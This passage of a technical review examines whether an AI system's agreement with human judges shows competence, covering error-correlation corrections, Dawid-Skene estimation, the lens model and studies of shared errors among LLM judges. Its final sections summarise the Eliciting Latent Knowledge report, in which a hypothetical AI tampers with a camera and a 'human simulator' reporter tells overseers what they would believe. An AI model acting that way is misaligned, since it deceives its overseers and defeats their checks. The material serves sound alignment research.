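The width of the range is twice the smallest of $a$, $1 - a$, $h$ and $1 - h$. A human who is right 98% of the time leaves a range of at most four percentage points, so agreement is then almost as good as a check against the criterion. A human who is right 80% of the time can leave a range of 40. (With more than two options, the same limits hold as long as $a + h$ is at least 1.)

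Checking some of the answers narrows the range far more than adding items does. When the system and the human give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so these items don't affect the difference between their scores. The system's lead over the human is the number of disagreements on which the system is right minus the number on which the human is right. For the solver this is 19 − 4 = 15, and for the mimic it is 2 − 8 = −6. By looking up the answers to the disagreements, at most 33 of the 100 items, an evaluator would learn that the solver is 21 points better than the mimic without needing to know how accurate the human was.

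### Correcting with an assumption

Where nobody can look up answers, an assumption has to replace the missing information. The earlier formula, $c = (a + h - 1)/(2h - 1)$, assumes that the system's errors are unrelated to the human's. The impossible 117% that it gave for the mimic exposed the failed assumption, but a milder failure can go unnoticed. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the share of items that both got right exceeds $c \times h$, the share that independence would produce. The exact relation is then

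$$c = \frac{a + h - 1 - 2\delta}{2h - 1}$$

For the mimic, $\delta$ is 0.72 − 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.128, and the formula returns the correct 74%. Each percentage point of $\delta$ that the evaluator ignores adds 3.3 points to the estimate with this human, who is right 80% of the time, and 10 points with a human who is right only 60% of the time. A system that is right on 75% of items and has a $\delta$ of just 0.03 agrees with the first human on 71% of items. The uncorrected formula puts its accuracy at 85%, which looks plausible.

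Dividing by $2h - 1$ also magnifies chance variation. With 100 items, the solver's estimated accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about ±14 points, even if the evaluator knows the human's accuracy exactly.

Errors can also coincide without copying. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises an earlier method for treating independence within each true label as independence over all items. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to half of the items. A human and a system are each right on every "no" item but on only 60% of the "yes" items, where they err independently. Both are right 80% of the time, and they agree on 76% of items. The formula then estimates the system's accuracy at 93%, because both made all their errors on the same half of the items.

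*BERT-as-a-Judge* contains a working example of such a correction. The researchers scored their judge, a small model that checks answers against a reference, on agreement with labels from the language model Nemotron. To estimate agreement with human labels instead, they use

$$A_H = (2\rho - 1)A_S + 1 - \rho$$

where $A_S$ is the judge's accuracy against Nemotron's labels, $A_H$ is its accuracy against human labels, and $\rho$ is how often Nemotron and the humans agree. This is the same relation run forwards, so it pulls a score towards 50%, while the earlier formula pushes an agreement rate away from it. With $\rho$ at 97.5%, the judge's 97.7% on multiple-choice questions becomes 95.3%.

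The correction assumes that whether the judge agrees with Nemotron is independent of whether Nemotron agrees with the humans. The researchers consider this consistent with their observations. But the judge was trained on about a million of Nemotron's labels and could have learned its mistakes. Items that labellers disagree on may also be harder to judge. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a classifier's error rate was 39.9% on the 37 items on which two labellers disagreed and 12.2% on the others. The assumption hardly matters for *BERT-as-a-Judge*, because the bounds put the judge's accuracy against human labels between 95.2% and 99.8% whether or not it holds.

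### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The formulas so far require the human's accuracy. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the accuracy of every rater and the right answer to every item together, using only the raters' labels. It works in four steps:

1. Guess the right answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Using these guesses, estimate how common each answer is and how often each rater gives each label when a particular answer is right. The second set of figures is the rater's confusion matrix.
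3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 uses the formula

$$P(y_i = k) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_m C^{(m)}_{k,\,\ell_{im}}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of items whose right answer is $k$, $\ell_{im}$ is rater $m$'s label for item $i$, and $C^{(m)}_{k,\ell}$ is how often that rater gives label $\ell$ when $k$ is right. Because of the matrices, the method can allow for a rater who is too quick to choose one label. But multiplying the raters' probabilities together is correct only if they err independently once the right answer is fixed.

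A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy at all. Suppose two answers are equally common, and each rater is as accurate on one as on the other. If raters 1 and 2 have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and err independently, their agreement rate $a_{12}$ satisfies $2a_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$. Three raters give three such equations for three unknowns, so

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}$$

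Take the human, the solver and a second person who is right 70% of the time, all with independent errors. The human agrees with the solver on 77% of items and with the second person on 62%, while the solver and the second person agree on 68%. For the human the right-hand side is 0.54 × 0.24 / 0.36 = 0.36, which gives an accuracy of 80%. The same calculation returns 95% and 70% for the others. (The evaluator must also assume that the raters are better than chance, because raters who were wrong equally often would agree just as much.)

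If the mimic replaces the second person, and the solver's errors are unrelated to the mimic's, the estimates become 100% for the human, 90% for the mimic and 77% for the solver. Each system's estimated accuracy is just its rate of agreement with the human. The mimic copies the human at the same rate whether the human is right or wrong, so the human's answers explain the pattern of agreement better than the right answers do, and the method treats them as the right answers.

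These three figures all look possible, but a fourth rater can expose the problem. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes estimating accuracies from every group of three among four classifiers. In its experiments, the groups' estimates agreed when error correlations were small and conflicted when they were large. If the second person joins the human, the solver and the mimic, the estimate of the human's accuracy is 80% from one group and 100% from another. The conflict doesn't show which group to trust. If the fourth rater is instead a second mimic that copies the human separately, all the groups agree on the wrong figures.

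Two raters are too few for the simple case, since they give only one agreement rate for estimating two unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) nevertheless applied the Dawid-Skene method to two language models' classifications of how programmers had used AI. The study started the estimation from 400 human labels and assumed that the models were more often right than wrong. The labels and the assumption supplied part of the information that a third independent rater would have provided.

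*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when several models label the same items and each has its own systematic bias. It also describes an extension, GLAD, which assigns a difficulty to each item as well as an ability to each rater. GLAD helps when raters err together because an item is hard, but not when they have learned the same mistake. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives an example in which two of three judges are very similar. A calculation that assumes the judges are independent predicts the wrong label in this example, even when it uses each judge's true error rates.

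*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that language models share training data and are often variants of one another, so it is doubtful that they are independent. On real AI judges, Kohli found that Dawid-Skene estimation and accuracy weighting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption and gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) also considers a range, using every set of accuracies that is logically consistent with the judges' answers, including those in which their errors are correlated.

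### The lens model equation

Psychologists who studied clinicians faced a related problem with ratings instead of right-or-wrong answers. Their framework, Egon Brunswik's lens model, places a set of cues between the judge and the criterion. A doctor can't observe a patient's future directly, for example, but sees test results that are related to it. Researchers fit one regression that predicts the criterion from the cues and another that predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. They then calculate five correlations:

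| Symbol | Name | What is correlated |
|---|---|---|
| $r_a$ | Achievement | The judge's ratings and the criterion |
| $R_e$ | Predictability of the criterion | The criterion and its regression's predictions |
| $R_s$ | Consistency of the judge | The judge's ratings and their regression's predictions |
| $G$ | Matching | The predictions of the two regressions |
| $C$ | Unmodelled knowledge | What the two regressions leave unexplained |

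The lens model equation connects them:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

The first term is the accuracy a judge gains by weighting the cues well and applying the weights consistently. The second comes from valid information that a weighted sum of the cues misses, such as a diagnostic combination of symptoms or a fact not recorded among the cues.

The regression fitted to the judge can itself make predictions. It applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency and contains none of the unmodelled knowledge, so its correlation with the criterion is $r_m = G R_e$. Its advantage over the judge is

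$$r_m - r_a = G R_e(1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

The model gains by removing the judge's inconsistency and loses by leaving out the judge's other knowledge. Rearranging the terms shows that, for a judge who isn't perfectly consistent, the model does better when

$$C < G\,\frac{R_e}{\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1 - R_s}{1 + R_s}}$$

$R_s$ measures how well the model predicts the judge, and $G R_e$ measures how well the model does the judge's task. If the judge's weights were unrelated to the criterion, $G$ would be zero, and a model that predicted the judge perfectly would still be useless for the task.

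### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg applied this equation to 29 clinical psychologists who had judged 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a model to each psychologist's ratings and another to the average of all 29. The last row of the table applies the inequality above to his figures:

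| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's correlation with the ratings ($R_s$) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Matching ($G$) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Predictability of the diagnosis ($R_e$) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Unmodelled knowledge ($C$) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Ratings' correlation with the diagnosis ($r_a$) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Model's correlation with the diagnosis ($r_m$) | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| $C$ above which the ratings beat the model | about 0.13 | about 0.09 |

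The models' predictions correlated at 0.77 with the typical clinician's ratings but at only 0.31 with the diagnosis. The first correlation barely constrains the second. If a clinician's ratings correlate at 0.28 with the diagnosis, a model that correlates at 0.77 with those ratings could correlate with the diagnosis at anywhere from −0.40 to 0.83.

Even so, 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. The gains were small, 0.03 on average and never more than 0.07. But when Goldberg fitted each model to only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% still did better than their clinicians.

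Averaging the ratings removed this advantage. The clinicians' random fluctuations partly cancelled out, so a model had less inconsistency to remove, and the clinicians' knowledge that it missed was enough to put the averaged ratings slightly ahead. The average was also more accurate than the typical clinician's model, but it required all 29 clinicians to rate every patient.

Both methods remove random error but leave shared misconceptions in place. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about some of the information and weight it wrongly, a model of their decisions will weight it wrongly too.

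The best clinician's ratings correlated with the diagnosis at 0.39, and the best model of a clinician reached 0.43, close to the 0.46 achieved by weights fitted directly to the diagnoses. But Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best judge without knowing the diagnoses. A clinician's consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Models of clinicians who agreed closely with the group performed about as well as the group's average, while models of those who agreed less were either much better or much worse. Choosing a judge by agreement with the group would have avoided the worst models but also excluded the best.

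### Results from other tasks

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers, based on almost 320,000 judgements. On average, judges' ratings correlated with the criterion at 0.55, and linear models of the judges would have reached 0.64. Average matching was 0.81, so judges usually weighted the cues fairly well, which explains why copying judges often works. The models' advantage was larger when the criterion was more predictable and the judges less consistent, and smaller when judges had more expertise or a chance to learn the task.

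The average advantage of 0.09 is probably too high. Many of the experimental papers didn't report $C$, so Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero, which they considered reasonable given how the experiments had generated their data. But when $C$ is zero and matching is positive, the equation implies that the model will beat any judge who isn't perfectly consistent. Karelaia and Hogarth also note that a proper test requires new cases, which their data didn't provide. 208 of the tasks were laboratory tasks, often with only two or three cues.

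Their data do give some support for treating predictability as a sign of competence. Judges tended to weight the cues better on tasks where they were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.42. But these are averages for groups of people doing different tasks, so an evaluator can't use them to determine which of two judges on the same task is better. Among Goldberg's clinicians, consistency didn't indicate who was the better judge.

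*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) examined bootstrapping, which here means replacing judges with models of their own judgements. It used tasks closer to real decisions and left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn the task. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, the models' average advantage was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13), and they did better than the judges in 42 tasks. The exceptions included four weather-forecasting tasks, which showed no difference, and an older study in which clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot-test results and beat their models by 0.14 to 0.19.

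The models' advantage was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the interval for experts included zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann then tried to correct for measurement error and similar problems, using 44 of the tasks. The overall advantage rose from 0.07 to 0.23, and it was now larger over experts (0.22) than over novices (0.17). The two analyses used different sets of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but the conflict leaves it unclear whether replacing experts or novices with their models helps more. The corrected figures are also estimates for better measurements than a hospital or employer using such a model would have.

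In four of the 52 tasks, the criterion was a judgement, so a model's "accuracy" measured only its agreement with another person. One study, for example, scored 13 physicians' ratings of heart failure against a single physician's judgement. The models' advantage was 0.03 in these tasks, compared with 0.08 in tasks with an objective criterion, but four tasks are too few to establish a difference.

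## Whether agreement can be high for the wrong reasons

If people's mistakes are random, a system that agrees with people unusually often is probably finding the right answers, because those are the main thing people's choices have in common. But if people tend to make the same mistakes, a system can also reach high agreement by making those mistakes. People who accept human agreement as the standard rely on mistakes being random, while those who would correct that standard or replace it with outcomes expect many mistakes to be shared.

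### When trained coders agree

Researchers often study large collections of text by having people label each item with codes from a fixed list. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained human coders and five language models each independently label 2,560 messages from educators on an AI platform for schools, using 72 codes such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". A message could receive several codes and averaged about two.

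Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of codes by dividing the number of codes that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one. If one coder labels a message "Grading" and "Unit Planning" and another labels it "Grading" and "Multimedia Use", they share one code out of three, an overlap of 0.33. On the roughly 285 messages that all three people had coded, the average overlap was 0.52 between two humans and 0.30 between a model and a human. If the models had to agree with humans as much as humans agree with each other, all five would fail.

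An education researcher with teaching experience, who had taken no part in the coding, then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing their source. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a human and the other from a model. The researcher clearly preferred one set in 515 of these, choosing the human's in 265 (51.5%) and the model's in 250 (48.5%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.537).

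| Model | Overlap with human coders | Comparisons with a human that the model won |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |

Agreement was still useful for comparing the models with one another. The three with the highest overlap also did best with the expert, and the two with the lowest did worst. Agreement was misleading only for comparing models with people. One likely reason is that the human coders had discussed borderline cases and worked out a common protocol over three rounds of calibration. Shared conventions raise the overlap between coders whether or not the conventions are good.

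Some results for individual codes suggest that the coders shared questionable conventions. They agreed moderately well about when a message concerned English language skills, with an overlap of 0.48. The expert preferred the model's set 61% of the time when only the model had applied this code, and the human's set 30% of the time when only the human had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders shared an overly cautious reading of the code. Caution alone doesn't explain the 30% figure, though, because cautious coders should usually be right when they do apply a code.

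The opposite happened with "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting help to students' levels. When only the human had applied the code, the expert sided with the human 86% of the time. When only the model had applied it, the expert sided with the model 27% of the time. Liu and colleagues list 12 codes for which they would prefer a model and 15 that still need a person.

These figures for single codes are rough. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases. The expert also chose between whole sets, so a code is counted as winning whenever its set wins, even if the expert chose the set because of a different code. And each comparison involved one coder, so a loss doesn't show that the other two coders had made the same choice.

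The even split between humans and models could also have come from an expert picking at random, but the models' win rates differ too much for that to be likely. If the expert had treated all five models alike, win rates as far apart as those in the table would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. The even split also depends on which models took part, and including only the top three would have favoured the models.

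The study's main weakness is that it relies on one expert, whose choice is also a human judgement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a different expert might have sided with the coders. The study is therefore good evidence that trained coders can agree on readings that a qualified outsider rejects, but weaker evidence that the coders were wrong, since the correct codes can't be determined from the messages.

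### Matching labels without reading for quality

A scorer can also match an answer key without assessing the quality that the key is supposed to record. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this is possible on public datasets for validating AI judges. In most of them, each item is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one.

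Chen and colleagues built three simple scorers that are "construct-blind", meaning that they have no access to the quality in question (the construct):

- The first sees only how long each response is.
- The second sees ten surface measurements, including the number of line breaks and punctuation marks and the share of digits, capital letters and hedging words such as "might".
- The third sees fragments of three to five characters.

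Each scorer is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted total into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights to some of the labels in a dataset and tested them on the rest, keeping items from the same source together. They repeated the procedure with shuffled labels to check that the method itself wasn't leaking the labels. The third scorer uses fragments of words, which carry some meaning, but none of the scorers measures whether a response is true or answers the question.

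| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Construction of the pairs | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | Construction of the pairs | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Construction of the pairs | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

Guessing would reproduce 50% of the human choices between paired responses. The fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses instead of pairs, and the scorers' agreement with those ratings was close to chance (a kappa of 0.07).

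RewardBench was designed to stop judges from succeeding by choosing the longer response. According to Chen and colleagues, the design reversed the length clue instead of removing it, so always choosing the shorter response is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench came closest to chance because it presents responses in three deliberately varied styles, which makes style a poor guide to the label.

The human votes in MT-Bench were the easiest labels to reproduce. People may simply like longer or better-formatted answers, or those features may correlate with real quality. Chen and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Either way, a scorer that uses length can help predict which answer people will like, but it may not identify the more accurate one.

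These results show that a scorer could match many of the labels for the wrong reason, but they don't show that AI judges do. The blind scorers had learned from each dataset's labels, so they could pick up patterns specific to that dataset. Chen and colleagues fitted a scorer to one dataset and tested it on another. The labels allowed this for only two combinations, and kappa was just 0.16 and 0.11. A judge that has never seen the labels can't exploit those patterns in the same way.

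Chen and colleagues therefore tested judges directly. They began with scientific sentences that claimed no more than the evidence supported and had a language model make one small edit to each. Some edits widened the claim, for example by changing "some" to "all", or made it more certain by deleting a word such as "may". Others changed only the wording, order or layout. Three people, who didn't know which sentence had been edited, decided whether the claim had become stronger. The test used the 342 edits for which at least two of the three confirmed the intended effect.

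The seven judges were mostly smaller, cheaper models. Each gave a grade, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts using a threshold at which the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that changed the claim. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of them. Deleted hedges were the hardest to detect, and the judges changed their verdict on an average of 21.0% of those edits.

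Most checks for bias in AI judges test only whether a judge ignores changes that don't matter. A judge that gave every sentence the same verdict would pass. The low detection rates are good evidence that a stable judge can miss what it is supposed to assess, at least among these models and for this quality. Some of the misses may come from coarse grading, since one judge used so few grades that only two thresholds were usable.

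### What a high match rate leaves out

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, examined 21 judges from nine companies, using about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the answer key is human preference, the judges matched between 78.8% and 85.1% of the human votes, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51.

The blind scorers reached 67.4% on the same benchmark, 17 points better than guessing, while these judges were 29 to 35 points better. Surface features could therefore account for about half of the judges' lead over guessing, though the comparison is approximate because the two studies used slightly different selections of votes.

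Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between match rates and kappas to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a match rate of 84.9%, which would give a kappa of about 0.70 if two answers were equally common, but its kappa was 0.51. The match rates leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them. Much of the gap probably arises because the judges did badly on these ties or rarely recognised them.

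A judge can also be very consistent for a bad reason, such as reliably favouring the response in one position. The small model Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 means giving the same verdicts every time. But when Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, the model changed its choice on 18.9% of the pairs in MT-Bench and 36.7% of those in the harder JudgeBench.

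Length seems to have mattered less. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But that result comes from one prompt and one way of measuring. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured length bias by adding meaningless padding to responses on another benchmark, LLMBar. Its measure of bias was 0.55 for the smallest model and still about 0.13 for the better ones. This is a more direct test than a correlation, though the two studies used different models.

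Norman and colleagues ranked the same 21 judges on MT-Bench, which tests whether a judge picks the response people preferred, and on JudgeBench, which tests whether it picks the correct one. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 took the top two places on both and matched about 96% of JudgeBench's labels, far more than the models of 2024 did.

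Across all 21 judges, the two rankings correlate at about 0.50, so agreement with human preferences only loosely predicted how well a judge recognised correct answers. The MT-Bench kappas are so close together that small differences can move a judge several places. Some of the mismatch between the rankings may therefore be noise, and some comes from the harder questions in JudgeBench. But an evaluator who used MT-Bench to choose a judge of correctness could have chosen Llama 3.3 70B over 16 others, most of which judged correctness better.

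### Judges that agree with one another

Evaluators sometimes take agreement among several AI judges as a sign that the verdict is right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each of 1,182 answers, and five language models rated the same answers. (The study covers 42 judges altogether, but only these five have scores that allow a comparison with several separate human raters.)

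The raters used three rubrics. "Task quality" covered requirements that a rater could verify. The other two were the linguistic acceptability of the answer and whether it contained hallucinations, meaning invented content. The figures are average correlations between the scores of two raters:

| Rubric | Two models | Two people | A model and a person | Model-person agreement as a share of human agreement |
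|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On the first two rubrics, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did, but agreed much less with people. Random error can't explain this pattern. Suppose all the raters, human and machine, were responding to the same quality and differed only in how noisily they did so. The correlation between a model and a person would then be

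$$r_{MP} = \sqrt{r_{MM}\, r_{PP}}$$

where $r_{MM}$ is the correlation between two models and $r_{PP}$ the correlation between two people. For linguistic acceptability this gives 0.36, well above the observed 0.21. Dividing the observed figure by the expected one estimates how closely what the models have in common matches what the people have in common. The result is 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for task quality. So the models share something that the people don't, and they share less of it when raters can verify the answer.

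Adding more judges helped only partly. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the average score of up to five models with the average of two people, and used a third person's scores as the human baseline. They report angles, which convert directly into correlations. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation rose from about 0.25 for one model to 0.38 for five, still below the third person's 0.43. On hallucinations, it rose from 0.29 to 0.41, compared with 0.44 for the third person. On task quality, just two models did better than the third person.

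Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that even an unlimited number of such models would remain below the human level on the first two rubrics. On hallucinations, the estimated shortfall is tiny, about 0.43 compared with 0.44 for humans. But averaging removes random errors, so the panel should have done much better than one person. It gained so little because its members share errors.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the models' common view as a shared blind spot, but they judge it against human scores. Whether an answer contains invented content is often a matter of fact, and human raters' scores correlated with one another at only 0.36. The models may have agreed with one another on some answers because they were right. The narrower gap on task quality also comes from a single rubric, and the gaps varied by language. In Bengali, the models agreed with one another much more than with people,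 while in Telugu there was almost no difference.

The coding study by Liu and colleagues has the same ambiguity. When all five models gave a message the same code, the human coders had also used it 63% of the time, compared with only 12% when a single model had applied the code. Agreement among the models therefore helped predict the human codes. But in the other 37% of cases, the models may have shared a mistake or the human coders may have overlooked the code.

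Benchmarks with fixed answers, such as LLMBar, can separate these possibilities. Yang and colleagues also had the same model judge each LLMBar pair several times and took a majority vote. The errors in repeated verdicts correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and at 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Under the formula Kohli used for the number of effective votes, five verdicts from a Qwen3 model count as barely more than one vote, and five from a MiniMax model count as about 1.3 or 1.4.

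Taking more votes from the same model therefore made little difference. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of pairs with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A model can be expected to repeat its own mistakes, but even panels of models from different companies were less accurate than they would have been with independent errors. This matches Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

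Together, these results establish that AI judges share errors on questions with fixed answers. The evidence that models share errors with people is less direct. It is mainly that surface features predict human votes, and a model that has learned to favour the same features would make some of the same mistakes. How often this happens depends on the task, the people and the model, so an evaluator has to measure it.

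### Checking the items people get wrong

Measures that don't use the right answers can't do this. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain. Zhu chose which claims to put in each answer, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. When leaving a claim out, Zhu often put in a similar-sounding sentence on the same topic instead.

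Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked each claim as present or absent, and 180 of the answers produced usable verdicts. Zhu calculated KR-20, a common reliability statistic that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts, which included mistakes, and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations, changing how much the answers varied in quality could move KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 without changing the judge's error rate.

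Comparing the verdicts with the right answers was much more informative. The judge was wrong in 4.7% of its verdicts, nearly always because it was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so someone using this judge to decide which answers pass would know which lines to rewrite.

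Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), which Zhu cites, shows that a judge's overall agreement with people can also be a poor guide to how well it performs *best-of-N* selection. In this procedure, a model writes several answers to one question and the judge picks the best. Suppose a judge gives every answer to an easy question a 9 and every answer to a hard one a 3. If people also rate the answers to easy questions higher, the judge's scores will correlate well with theirs, but the judge can't choose between two answers to the same question.

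To find out whether a system's agreement with people comes from competence or from shared mistakes, an evaluator needs items with known right answers and a human response to each. The system's accuracy on the items that the human got wrong can then be compared with its accuracy on the rest:

| | Right when the human was right | Right when the human was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 76 of 80 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
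| Mimic | 72 of 80 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

The two systems have nearly the same accuracy in the first column but very different accuracy in the second. If a system is about as accurate in both columns, its mistakes are unrelated to the human's, and more agreement would indicate more competence. If it is far less accurate in the second column, much of its agreement consists of shared errors.

Real results will usually lie between these two, partly because the questions that people get wrong tend to be harder for everyone. A lower score in the second column therefore doesn't prove that the system learned its mistakes from people. When questions have several wrong options, counting how often the system gives the same wrong answer as the person helps. Even then, both may have made the same mistake independently, which matters for explaining the errors but not for interpreting the score.

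The check needs more items than the example suggests. With 50 human errors, the second column has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points either way, and if people are wrong on a fifth of the items, finding 50 errors means verifying about 250 items. The evaluator must also choose the items without looking at the system's answers. Investigating only the cases where the system and the person disagree is enough to learn which of them is more accurate, but every human error found that way is one that the system didn't share, so with two options even the mimic would score 100% in the second column.

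## Whether the gap grows when systems train on approval or outperform their judges

Checking a system on the items people get wrong measures the gap between agreement and competence at one moment. The gap could grow when developers train systems on human judgements, because a system rewarded for answers people approve of may learn to make mistakes they approve of. It could also grow as systems become more capable, because a system that knows more than its judges can make mistakes they can't catch. If neither happens, an evaluator can measure the gap once and keep using the same correction, but otherwise that correction may be too small for the next model.

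### Two reporters

The theoretical case for a widening gap comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences produce a good video by tampering with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so its designers would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

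To do this, they train an extra part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. People supply the training answers, in simple cases where they can tell what happened. Two very different reporters could result:

- The **direct translator** puts what the predictor has worked out about the vault into human terms.
- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

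The two give identical answers when people judge correctly, so the training score can't distinguish between them. They differ only when people are fooled, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Human mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse by favouring a human simulator over a direct translator. On the 100 items of the running example, a direct translator that answers every item correctly will match only 80 of the human's labels, while a perfect human simulator will match all 100. Removing the 20 wrong labels only produces a tie, with both matching all 80 that remain.

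The human simulator is an extreme version of the mimic, except that the right answer is available inside the system and the reporter doesn't use it. A more capable human simulator predicts people's conclusions better, but its answers are no more accurate than those conclusions.

### How the remedies fared

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would always produce the direct translator. For each proposal, they tried to describe a case in which training would still produce the human simulator.

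Some proposals improve the labels. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera and then label the video knowing what really happened. These labels would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but the reporter could instead simulate an ideal viewer who checks for every trick a human could invent. AI assistants could teach people about further tricks, but the predictor might still learn things faster than anyone could explain them.

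Other proposals leave the labels alone and penalise some feature that the human simulator is likely to have:

| What the penalty targets | Why it should favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simulating people requires a description of their whole picture of the world | If the predictor's own picture is large enough, translating it takes an even longer description |
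| Computation time | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | The training questions may be easy enough to make simulation cheap |
| Reliance on the predicted video | The translator can answer before the predictor has finished the video | Once a thief has disabled the camera, what people will believe is settled before the theft happens |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator's answer changes when tampering becomes visible | The reporter can learn to look consistent to the people checking it |

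Early the following year, the centre offered prizes for new ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to those that survived every counterexample published by then. The centre then described further counterexamples to the main kinds of proposals.

One winning proposal would penalise abrupt changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer then flips from "stolen" to "safe", although the events have hardly changed. The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes, so even the direct translator's answers would change abruptly.

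These counterexamples show that each method could fail, not that it would fail in a real system. The report considers the worst case by design, and Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for that case at perhaps 50%.

Work on the problem has continued. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* tries to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from those in which someone tampers with the camera. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's returning executive director describes its agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour and using them to detect misalignment.

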